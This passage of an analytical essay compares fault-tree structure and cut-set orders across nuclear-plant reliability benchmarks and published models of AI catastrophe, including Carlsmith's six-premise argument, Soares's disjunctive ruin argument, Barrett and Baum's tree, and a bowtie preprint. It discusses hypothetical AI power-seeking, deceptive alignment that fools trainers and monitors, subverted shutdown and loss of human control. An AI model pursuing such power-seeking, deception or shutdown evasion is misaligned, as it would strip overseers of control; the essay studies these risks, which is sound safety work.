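Vesely and colleagues call numbers like this absurd. VTT's figure of nearly 8 in a million is more than 10 trillion times higher, because identical processors can fail together from a single cause.

### Deciding which parts can fail together

Every team therefore had to judge which parts might share a cause of failure. A team could group all the processors because they are identical, separate those that compare measurements from those that count votes, or group only those that perform exactly the same function. At first each team decided for itself, and Porthin and colleagues report that this caused "extreme variability" in the results. This variation could have hidden the other differences the study was meant to compare, so the teams agreed on one cautious set of groups.

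Porthin and colleagues publish no figure for the original spread, but a later test gives some idea of how much the teams' disagreements could affect the results. One of the main disagreements had been whether a single cause could disable both subsystems. When the teams reran their models assuming that none could, the probability that the shutdown signal fails dropped roughly a thousandfold, from between 2.4 and 5.4 in 10,000 to between 1.2 and 3.4 in 10 million. This assumption affected the results much more than a ninetyfold difference in the number of events had.

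Some of the remaining disagreement came from incorrect merges. The protection system has 16 identical input modules, which can fail in 65,535 different combinations, too many for the teams' software to handle comfortably. NRG and ÚJV took a shortcut by merging every combination of four or more failed modules into one event, which they treated as a total failure. Most of those combinations would leave the system working. The shortcut gave a probability of 3.3 in 10,000, while EDF and VTT, who sorted the combinations by their effects in a spreadsheet, got 0.26 in 10,000. This difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between NRG's higher core damage figure and the others.

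GRS combined the hardware and software failures of each unit into one event and applied a single common-cause factor of about 4% to it. Most of the other teams assumed that if one copy of a program fails, all identical copies fail with it. As a result, software accounts for less than 4% of the losses of the protection system in GRS's model, compared with 66 to 70% in the models of EDF, VTT and KAERI. GRS's core damage figure is still only about 6% above VTT's, because its higher estimate for hardware more than offset its lower one for software. The problem is therefore not visible in the total, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to spend money on better software.

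The teams also disagreed about what their agreed failure probability for application software, 1 in 10,000, referred to. ÚJV applied it to a whole subsystem and divided it between the two units that run such software, while the other teams gave each unit the full figure. Together with a similar disagreement over operating software, this made the total for software about 0.66 in 10,000 on ÚJV's reading and 1.6 in 10,000 on the usual one. Splitting an event into parts under an OR gate preserves its probability only if the modeller knows whether the original number described the whole or each part.

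### Other comparisons between modellers

European engineers had been running such exercises since the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised to measure the uncertainties in risk assessment. They covered system reliability, common cause failures, human error and event sequences. In the second, described in *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed the same backup water supply at Grohnde, a German reactor. Dependence between failures was central to both this exercise and DIGMAP.

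Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report a similar finding for a different kind of model. Six organisations used six computer codes to estimate the harm from the same imaginary release of radiation, and the results depended significantly on how each team interpreted the task and set its parameters. Clarifying the task over three rounds of calculation reduced this "user effect", much as repeated discussion had brought the DIGMAP models closer together.

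Dang and colleagues also report that a more realistic successor to DIGMAP, involving five organisations, was close to completion in July 2026. *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture* presents a VTT model for that study. The model again uses only high-level events and common cause failures, with the complex calculations done in the background. VTT chose this approach because common cause calculations are difficult.

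### What the engineers had to work with

The DIGMAP teams all worked from the same written design, yet they needed several rounds of discussion to agree on how the system would behave when partly broken. People modelling AI catastrophe have no such shared design. AI companies keep changing their models, monitoring and release rules, so two modellers may be describing different systems without realising it.

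The reactor's parts also had clear boundaries. A processor is a distinct piece of equipment. An earlier Nuclear Energy Agency project had also defined five levels of detail for such systems, from the whole protection system down to basic components. DIGMAP stopped one level above the bottom because the lowest level would have made the models extremely complex. Nobody has defined comparable boundaries for "alignment fails" and "oversight fails". If an AI system deceives its testers, one modeller might count that as part of "alignment fails" and another as part of "oversight fails".

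Porthin and colleagues think that engineers can estimate failure rates for single pieces of hardware well from existing data, but that they have few data on common causes, especially in large groups of components, and very few on software. Liu, Ma and Lane reported in July 2026 that operating experience with digital systems in nuclear plants is still limited and that engineers do not classify the failures consistently. DIGMAP avoided the problem by using invented failure rates, and the teams adjusted some of them to keep mechanical and digital failures in balance. The teams' agreement is therefore evidence about modelling methods but gives little information about the risk from any real reactor.

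There is no service record for "alignment fails" in the sense that matters for a catastrophe, so the advice to stop where data are obtainable gives no reason to stop there. It favours narrower events whose frequency someone could measure, such as a reviewer missing a fault that a tester has planted. Even good measurements of this kind would not show how often several reviewers miss the same fault for the same reason. The DIGMAP teams disagreed most about this sort of question, and they could settle it by agreeing on a definition because they only wanted to compare methods. That would not work for two people who disagree about whether one cause could make both alignment and oversight fail, if they want to know how likely a catastrophe is.

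## Carlsmith's six-premise argument counted at different levels of detail

Several people have restated the same written argument about AI catastrophe with different numbers of steps, which makes it the closest equivalent to the reactor teams' shared design. Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Its top event is an existential catastrophe by 2070 that results from AI systems seeking power over people in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

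The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over humans. The premise labels in this table come from Thorstad's (2026) critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

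| Label | Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
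| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument is a premise chain because Carlsmith judges each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. The main doubt about Incentives is that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work instead. For Alignment Difficulty, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release and is unsure how often a system would deceive its testers. The 40% for Disempowerment reflects the gap between a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) and the loss of all human control.

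Carlsmith stresses that the estimates are rough. Low-end and high-end figures for the same six premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Setting Possibility and Incentives to 100% would raise the product only to 9.9%, so at least part of the increase must come from the later premises or from scenarios outside the six.

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length, and the shorter version became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). There are still six premises, and they hardly changed. Thorstad takes their wording directly from the chapter, describes the 2021 version as slightly expanded, and notes that Carlsmith still makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones. The conclusion, which Carlsmith quoted in *Shorter version of report on existential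 risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), puts the risk at more than 10%, roughly double the earlier estimate.

### From six events to one

If each premise is a basic event, the argument has one minimal cut set, of order 6. The next table reduces that order in steps, using the 2021 estimates.

| Version | Order | Probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six premises | 6 | 0.65, 0.8, 0.4, 0.65, 0.4, 0.95 | 0.051 |
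| Possibility and Incentives become background conditions | 4 | 0.4, 0.65, 0.4, 0.95 | 0.099 |
| Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking merge into "alignment fails" | 3 | 0.26, 0.4, 0.95 | 0.099 |
| Catastrophe becomes part of the definition of the top event | 2 | 0.26, 0.4 | 0.104 |
| The rest merges into "misaligned takeover" | 1 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

Merging premises leaves the product unchanged, but two other steps change it. Treating Possibility and Incentives as background conditions nearly doubles it to 0.099, which is the probability of catastrophe if people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so. Multiplying by 0.52, the probability of those two conditions, brings back the original 0.051. A writer who treats the two premises as background but still quotes 5% has therefore made a mistake. The product also changes when Catastrophe becomes part of the definition, because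 the top event is then disempowerment of any kind, including the one case in twenty that Carlsmith thinks might not be catastrophic.

A modeller who only merges events can also reach order 3. Merging the premises in pairs gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.26 and 0.38, with a product of 0.051. The same argument therefore has two third-order versions, and one gives almost twice the probability of the other. To compare them, a reader needs to know what each modeller assumed.

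The merged event "alignment fails" also requires more here than in the small tree T = M + A·O, where it meant only that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Here the system must also do enormous damage after deployment, which means that some oversight has already failed. Two modellers could both give "alignment fails" a probability of 0.26 and still disagree about the danger because they define the event differently.

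The order can go up as well. Carlsmith discusses several ways in which people might stop harmful power-seeking before it led to total loss of control, and these suggest splitting Disempowerment into three steps:

- People fail to contain the systems that have caused the damage.
- The wider reaction, such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements, fails to prevent worse incidents.
- Humans fail to reach a compromise that would leave them with a share of power.

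If each step has a probability of about 0.74 given the earlier ones, all three occur with probability 0.4, as before. The order rises from 6 to 8, and the product stays at 0.051. The same split turns the fourth-order version in the table into another sixth-order version, with different events from Carlsmith's six and a product of 0.099. Knowing that an argument of this kind has order 6 is therefore not enough to identify the version.

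Carlsmith also gives a three-premise version, partly to address the worry that adding premises tends to lower the final estimate (the "multiple stage fallacy"). It keeps Possibility at 65%, puts Alignment Difficulty at 35%, and merges the rest into a single premise at 20%. Alignment Difficulty is lower than before because Carlsmith no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer unsafe systems would look attractive to deploy.

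The product is 4.6%, slightly below the original 5.1%, though Carlsmith rounds both to 5%. The shorter version should be at least as probable as the original, because any future in which all six premises are true also makes these three true. The last estimate would have to be about 23% to match the original total. Carlsmith regards differences of this size as noise, and they are far too small to affect the argument. But they show that even a careful author who is trying to be consistent can get a slightly different total by counting the premises differently.

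Carlsmith's stated reason for using six premises is that they divide the main uncertainties into "chunks" that feel about right. This is a sensible reason when explaining a personal judgement, and it resembles the engineers' practice of choosing a level of detail to suit the purpose. But it gives someone with different uncertainties no reason to use the same six.

### Whether the premises are events

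These counts assume that every premise is an event that occurs or does not. Power-Seeking and Disempowerment are clearly events. Possibility and Incentives are more like circumstances, which a fault tree often treats as background conditions. Catastrophe is a judgement about the value of something that has already happened, although it depends partly on facts, such as what the AI systems would do with a future they controlled.

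Alignment Difficulty fits least well, because it compares how hard two kinds of system are to build. This comparison can make a disaster more likely, but it isn't one of the things that go wrong. It also doesn't strictly belong in a minimal cut set. Even if safe APS systems were about as easy to build as dangerous ones, a careless or hurried company could still build a dangerous one. Carlsmith expects developers to differ widely in caution. Harmful power-seeking by the dangerous system could occur, spread and disempower humanity even though the premise was false.

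The effect on the total could be noticeable. Carlsmith gives no probability for Power-Seeking when Alignment Difficulty is false. If it were 10%, and the later estimates stayed the same, this route would add

0.52 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points, to the original 5.1%.

A modeller can repair the premise by replacing the comparison with an event. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does this in a table that matches Carlsmith's premises with its own claims. It replaces Alignment Difficulty with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. It also has a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Turning the argument into events therefore changed the list of premises as well as their wording.

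A further problem affects the premises that are plainly events. If AI systems have permanently disempowered humanity by seeking power, they have certainly sought power with enormous effects, and somebody was evidently able to build them. Disempowerment therefore cannot occur without Power-Seeking and Possibility. When one event cannot occur without another, requiring both is the same as requiring the first. Writing p₁ to p₆ for the premises in order,

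p₁·p₄·p₅ = p₅

Incentives and Alignment Difficulty do not disappear in this way, but neither is strictly necessary. Carlsmith notes that someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. On a strict reading, the minimal cut set is therefore {Disempowerment, Catastrophe}, which has order 2, or order 1 if Catastrophe is part of the definition.

The modeller can keep the order at 6 only by reading Disempowerment as the *additional* step from a trillion dollars of damage to a total loss of control. Carlsmith's 40% is the probability of that step, so multiplying the six probabilities is correct. But this step can happen only after the others, whereas a reactor's second pump can fail whether or not the first one has. The six premises are better understood as successive stages of one scenario, and the number of stages depends on how the modeller divides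 it.

### What happens when the premises lose their conditions

Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims. This makes the logic easier to follow, since a critic can deny one of them, but Carlsmith's percentages no longer apply. The 40% for Disempowerment is its probability if the first four premises are true. Without that assumption, Carlsmith's estimates give 5.4%, the running product in the first table.

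The difference matters to anyone who estimates each of Thorstad's claims separately and then multiplies. Several of the claims refer back to earlier ones ("some *such* misaligned systems will seek power"), so a careful reader's estimates would already allow for the earlier claims. Multiplying all six running products gives about 0.0026%. This is nearly 2,000 times too low because it counts Possibility six times, Incentives five times, and so on. Thorstad uses the list to show where critics can object and doesn't do this calculation.

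Thorstad's objection bears on the count because it targets instrumental convergence, which arguments for both Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking rely on. This is the idea that power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. Thorstad replies that agents can find something useful without pursuing it by every available means. Most people would find more money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument works only if AI systems would want power so much that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this.

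If instrumental convergence is the main reason why both premises might be true, then both depend on one fact about AI systems, like the two fire pumps that run off one engine. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states this shared assumption once, in an argument with three premises: agents tend to seek power by default, developers cannot reliably remove such tendencies before deployment, and superhuman agents seeking power could do catastrophic harm.

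The same paper describes Thorstad's case as mainly negative, in that it finds a lack of support for instrumental convergence but does not claim to refute it. A successful objection of this kind should lower a reader's estimate for both premises together, but it does not make either premise false, and only a false premise would prevent the catastrophe.

### One false premise blocks one route

If all six premises are necessary, each one is a minimal path set by itself. A reader could find reassurance in the fact that catastrophe requires all six to hold, or in the equivalent fact that the failure of any one would prevent it.

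Carlsmith also writes out this second version, as six ways the world might avoid catastrophe, each corresponding to the failure of one premise. Their probabilities are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each assuming that the earlier premises hold. We multiply each figure by the probability that all the earlier premises hold to get the probability that its premise is the first to fail.

| Chain first breaks at | Probability |
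|---|---|
| Possibility | 35.0% |
| Incentives | 13.0% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 31.2% |
| Power-Seeking | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% |
| Total | 94.9% |

In Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, more than four fifths of the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe comes from the first three premises, which concern the period before any AI system has done serious damage. The six path sets have the same order but contribute very different amounts to that probability. These amounts also depend on the sequence of the premises, because a future in which several premises are false is counted only under the first false one.

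This analysis assumes that no other route leads to the top event. Carlsmith says that other routes exist, so the product is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, developers might release systems that do not look attractive to deploy, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. In an April 2021 comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that introduced the report, Rob Bensinger noted that Carlsmith treated the probability of "scenarios in which (1)-(6) are true" as roughly the whole risk.

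Let R stand for all the other routes. Then

T = p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄·p₅·p₆ + R

T′ = (p₁′ + p₂′ + p₃′ + p₄′ + p₅′ + p₆′)·R′

Now no premise is a path set by itself, because safety also requires preventing R. If R adds one or two points to Carlsmith's 5.1%, completely blocking the six-premise route removes between 72% and 84% of the risk from power-seeking AI. R still leaves out disasters that do not centre on power-seeking by AI, such as people using AI systems to seize power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that claims about overall risk also require examining alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

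In Carlsmith's own summary, learning that one or more of the premises was false would leave Carlsmith "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century. This modest claim is reasonable if a false premise blocks most of the danger, and it doesn't require every premise to be strictly necessary.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

In contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that survival requires many things to go right, while ruin takes up most of the possible outcomes. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he put the probability of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He was answering the many readers who had assumed that such a forecast must depend on a long series of unlucky events.

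The requirements fall into three groups. The state of the world must give at least one leading organisation a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, which includes foreseeing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that builds AGI must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs and avoid leaking its technology. Write w, t and o for a failure in the world, the technical work and the organisation. Then

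ruin = w + t + o

There are three cut sets of order 1 and one path set, {w, t, o}. Soares lists 16 main requirements within the three groups. Counting each separately gives 16 cut sets of order 1 and one path set of order 16. If the requirements were independent and equally likely to be met, a 10% chance of survival would mean that each of the three groups had a probability of about 0.46 of being met, or each of the 16 requirements a probability of about 0.87. A long list of requirements can therefore make ruin look likely even when each requirement seems easy to meet, just as a long list of premises can make catastrophe look unlikely.

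Soares anticipates this objection and accepts that the requirements are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than multiplication would give. However many problems Soares lists, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that humanity turns out to be far more competent than it now looks. Some requirements also trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. In that case, an organisational failure would be fatal only in combination with a technical weakness, and the cut set would have order 2.

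Carlsmith divides the catastrophe into stages, from the first feasible systems to the loss of human control, whereas Soares divides the ways people might fail to make AI safe. Soares assumes that there is an alignment problem to solve under some time pressure. A commenter objected that Soares did not list as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is close to Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise.

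MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues for a related claim, that AI systems able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It describes this claim as disjunctive too (an OR split of the systems' capability), because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough.

One tree can contain both arguments. If we treat Soares's three failures as the ways in which Carlsmith's "alignment fails" could come about, then

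T = p₁·p₂·(w + t + o)·p₅·p₆

This tree has three cut sets of order 5. If we treat Possibility, Incentives, Disempowerment and Catastrophe as background conditions, only w + t + o remains, which has three cut sets of order 1. The two counts are compatible, although the match is not exact because Carlsmith's event includes a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith's and Soares's probabilities are much harder to reconcile. Setting those four premises to certainty raises Carlsmith's 2021 estimate from 5% to 26%, still far below Soares's 90%, so they must also disagree about how likely "alignment fails" is. They disagree about the background as well. Soares's figure is unconditional, so if AI ruin requires Possibility, Incentives and Disempowerment, Soares must give each a probability above 90%. Carlsmith's 2021 figures for these were 65%, 80% and 40%, each conditional on the earlier premises.

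## Published AI catastrophe models compared by cut-set order

Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, whereas Carlsmith wrote an argument in premises. The tree's top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree covers only superintelligences that develop from a "seed AI", a system that can keep improving its own software or hardware until it far surpasses its makers.

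### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum describe this catastrophe at three levels of detail. Their prose description has five steps: people create a seed AI, the AI improves itself, this produces one or more superintelligences, the superintelligences gain "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate the world completely), and they use it to cause a catastrophe. The second layer of the tree has only two conditions, that a superintelligence gains this advantage and that its actions are unsafe. The third layer splits each condition into three.

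| A superintelligence gains decisive advantage | Its actions are unsafe |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People create a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it from acting unsafely |

Every condition in these layers must hold, so the cut-set order is 5, 2 or 6, depending on which conditions the reader counts. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because many of the values are too uncertain. A reader therefore has only the model's structure to judge by, and could easily mistake "six conditions" for a measure of safety.

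At least one of the six, the possibility of superintelligence, is a background condition rather than a failure. Barrett and Baum also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that nobody could deter a superintelligence with so much power. A modeller who agrees can drop the deterrence condition without changing the probability, because the condition is certain to hold. Leaving out both conditions reduces the order from six to four.

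Three of the six conditions have branches of their own. A seed AI can come about in seven ways. Six are single events, such as creating a program with a special talent for AI research. The seventh is emulating a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation, so it is a cut set of order 3.

Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if limits on the AI's takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but then restate this as the AI taking off *and* nobody containing it. Their model has six kinds of takeoff and two ways for the later containment to fail, so "or" gives eight cut sets of order 1 and "and" gives twelve of order 2. The "and" version fits their definition of containment better, because a superintelligence that stays confined has not gained decisive advantage.

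Barrett and Baum label some gates "AND/OR?" in the branch for human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, because nobody knows which type they should be. Four kinds of measure can go into the seed AI before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else. Their failures are b₁ to b₄, and d is the failure of measures taken during takeoff. The last column of this table gives the lowest cut-set order for the whole tree, assuming an AND gate for containment and one of the single-event routes to a seed AI.

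| Before and during takeoff | The four early measures | Human attempts fail if | Lowest order in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | b₁·b₂·b₃·b₄·d | 11 |
| AND | OR | (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)·d | 8 |
| OR | AND | b₁·b₂·b₃·b₄ + d | 7 |
| OR | OR | b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + d | 7 |

The difference between 7 and 11 depends on facts about AI, such as whether safe goals would be of any use if they did not stay stable. It does not depend on the level of detail, because the basic events are the same in every row. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates a probability, which treats the order as uncertain.

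A takeoff too fast for people to intervene is a shared event, because it defeats the limits on takeoff and leaves no time for safety measures during it. This reduces the lowest cut-set order from 11 to 10 if both uncertain gates are AND.

Barrett and Baum also draw a version of the goal-safety branch sorted by three lines of research instead of by measure. Each line can fail for five reasons, either before or during takeoff, so it has ten possible failures. If success in any one line is enough, all three must fail, and the branch has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cut sets of order 3. The whole tree then has 84,000 cut sets, the smallest of order 9.

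### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes two ways each premise could be false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
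- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Writing t, c, a and o for the four failures,

T = (t·c)·(a·o)

If each bracket is one event, as in the original argument, the cut set has order 2. Removing the brackets splits each premise into two events joined by AND, which raises the order to 4 and gives four minimal path sets of one event each.

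Cappelen and colleagues estimate each layer's chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the chances of failure, as in Carlsmith's chain. Someone who gives every layer a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% (0.5⁴) probability that humanity is destroyed. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. These probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561, which Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe as the ratio between the optimist's and pessimist's probabilities of survival. Those are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three. The paper also gives a range of 24% to 81% for someone who puts each layer between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

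Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. To support this, they merge the four layers back into two. If a plateau of either kind has at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment or oversight must work at least 75% of the time to keep the risk at or below 5%, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. They call this a strong attitude for an optimist to have to take. The same requirement looks milder with four layers, since alignment and oversight together reach 75% if each has a 50% chance of working, and the two plateaus together reach 80% if each has a chance of about 55%.

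Cappelen and colleagues also consider the next few thousand years, and their main argument against oversight is that small risks accumulate. If oversight had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, independently of other years, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. Splitting "oversight fails" by year is an OR split that gives a thousand cut sets of order 4, so the danger over such a long period comes from the number of cut sets.

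Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but they later note that AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be both badly aligned and harder to oversee. If one such conflict were enough to defeat both layers, the cut set would have order 3. In another of their examples, a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. A tree made only of AND and OR gates cannot represent a working safeguard that helps to cause the catastrophe, because preventing a failure in such a tree never causes the top event.

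### Two replies that redraw the paths

Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, objects that a technical plateau might not save anyone. The objection draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which powerful agents cause a sudden disaster, and accumulative ones. In an accumulative disaster, the widespread use of AI gradually weakens economic, political and military systems until some shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which no single bank has to plan. AI of ordinary ability might be enough. If f means that society has become fragile in this way and s means that a large enough shock arrives, one way to draw the objection is

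T = t·c·a·o + f·s

The new cut set has order 2. None of the four original layers is still a path set on its own, because survival now requires blocking both routes. Each of the eight minimal path sets pairs one of the four layers with preventing f or s. Vredenburgh also doubts that an accident would prompt a ban in time, since a weakening system can look robust until it reaches a tipping point, and suggests something like the stress tests that central banks use. The 6.25% in the earlier example is then only a lower bound.

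Svarc's *Defending Alignment* questions one of the events but not the routes. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will come into conflict with people, for instance because companies will build them to serve some people's interests over others'. Svarc replies that nation states also favour some people over others and fight, but that this alone gives little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. The argument needs the further premise that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best option would be to seek power even if doing so meant destroying humanity.

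In the tree, Svarc's objection is an AND split of "alignment fails" into "AI goals conflict with human goals" and "the conflict gives AI a reason to destroy humanity". The order rises from 4 to 5, and the total stays the same if the original estimate already allowed for the second step. But if a reader put the failure of alignment at 0.8 because conflict seemed likely, and now thinks that only half of such conflicts would give AI a reason to destroy humanity, the estimate should fall to 0.4, which halves the risk of destruction. Svarc's objection is therefore about the evidence, and the extra step only makes it easier to see.

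### Six threats and their barriers

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates a median probability of 12.8% that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It gives numbers for nearly every part of its model, a "bowtie" with a fault tree on the left for the causes of the top event and an event tree on the right for its consequences. Each of six threats leads to loss of control only if every barrier against it fails.

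| Threat | Probability of threat | Probability that each barrier fails | Order | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | confinement 0.6, computing limits 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 4 | 0.0162 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | safety tests 0.5, international rules 0.55, computing limits 0.4 | 4 | 0.0198 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | corrigibility training 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 4 | 0.0270 |
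| Locked-in values | 0.12 | oversight protocols 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 4 | 0.0149 |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | hardware failsafe 0.65, kill switches 0.6, computing limits 0.4 | 4 | 0.0218 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | access control 0.45, international rules 0.55 | 3 | 0.0248 |

The products add up to 0.124. The published median is slightly higher because the model draws each value from a range, and most of the threat ranges extend further up than down. Order is a poor guide to probability here, since misuse has the only third-order cut set but deceptive alignment, with order 4, is more probable.

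Deceptive alignment means that an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while hiding different ones. Its path is

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

Corrigibility training, which teaches a system to accept correction, and alignment techniques both try to give the system acceptable goals. A modeller could merge the threat and the failure of these two barriers into one basic event, "a deceptive system survives training", with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.054. The cut set would then contain only this event and the failure of monitoring, so its order would fall from 4 to 2 while its probability stays at 0.054 × 0.5 = 0.027.

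The table has 17 barrier entries but only 11 different names. If each entry is a separate barrier, blocking all six paths takes at least six working barriers, one for each threat. If entries with the same name are the same barrier, three are enough. For example, computing limits block self-improvement, power-seeking and subverted shutdown, alignment techniques block deceptive alignment and locked-in values, and international rules block misuse. Five other sets of three would also work. The cut-set orders are the same in both cases, so a reader who looked only at them would miss the difference in how many barriers are needed.

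Sharing barriers between threats barely changes the total probability of losing control. The exact figure is 11.8% if the threats are independent and every entry is a separate barrier. It falls to 11.4% if the repeated barriers are shared, because several paths then tend to open at the same time.

Dependence among the barriers *within* a path matters much more. The model assumes that these barriers fail independently, but a system clever enough to deceive its trainers might well deceive its monitors too. In the extreme case, the stronger barriers fail only when the weaker ones do, so the probability of each path is the probability of its threat times the failure probability of its strongest barrier. The probability of the deceptive alignment path then rises from 0.027 to 0.09, and the total probability from 0.124 to 0.377.

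That is far outside the preprint's 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is narrow because the model draws every value independently, so high and low draws mostly cancel out. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, setting all six threats to the bottom of their ranges gives 8.2% and setting them all to the top gives 17.9%, both outside the interval.

The preprint also presents its 12.8% result as consistent with expert estimates, but this agreement gives the result little independent support because many of the inputs came from the same experts. Its sources for self-improvement include Carlsmith's 65% for the possibility of dangerous systems, and its sources for power-seeking include Carlsmith's 80% for incentives. These are successive steps in Carlsmith's chain, but the preprint uses them to support two alternative threats under an OR gate. The preprint notes that many of its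 other values are inferences without a direct quotation.

### The same top event

The orders of the three models do not show which model makes catastrophe hardest to reach, because the models cover different outcomes. Barrett and Baum's model has six conditions, and they assume that a superintelligence gaining decisive advantage is not in itself a catastrophe. The preprint's model has three or four events, and its top event is the loss of control. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as catastrophes, but not AI systems merely holding political power.

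Barrett and Baum's closest equivalent to loss of control is the left half of their third layer, which has order 3. Alternatively, we can extend the preprint's model to its consequence "human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction". Three more barriers must then fail: emergency shutdown (failure probability 0.7), emergency isolation (0.65) and international enforcement (0.5). The orders rise to 6 and 7, and the probability falls to 0.128 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 2.9%. With either top event, the apparent gap in order between the two models almost disappears.

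The preprint's expected severity is only 1.85 on a ten-point scale, largely because the formula for that score includes the model's low probability of losing control, 12.8%. The score is therefore little evidence for the preprint's suggestion that such later barriers would keep the harm fairly low once control was lost.

### How much detail is worth having

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a case for detailed models, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that risk models need both step-by-step scenarios, to give a full picture of the risk, and estimates, to compare safety measures. They complain that people tend to quantify what is easy to measure, such as an AI model's test score, instead of the steps that matter most.

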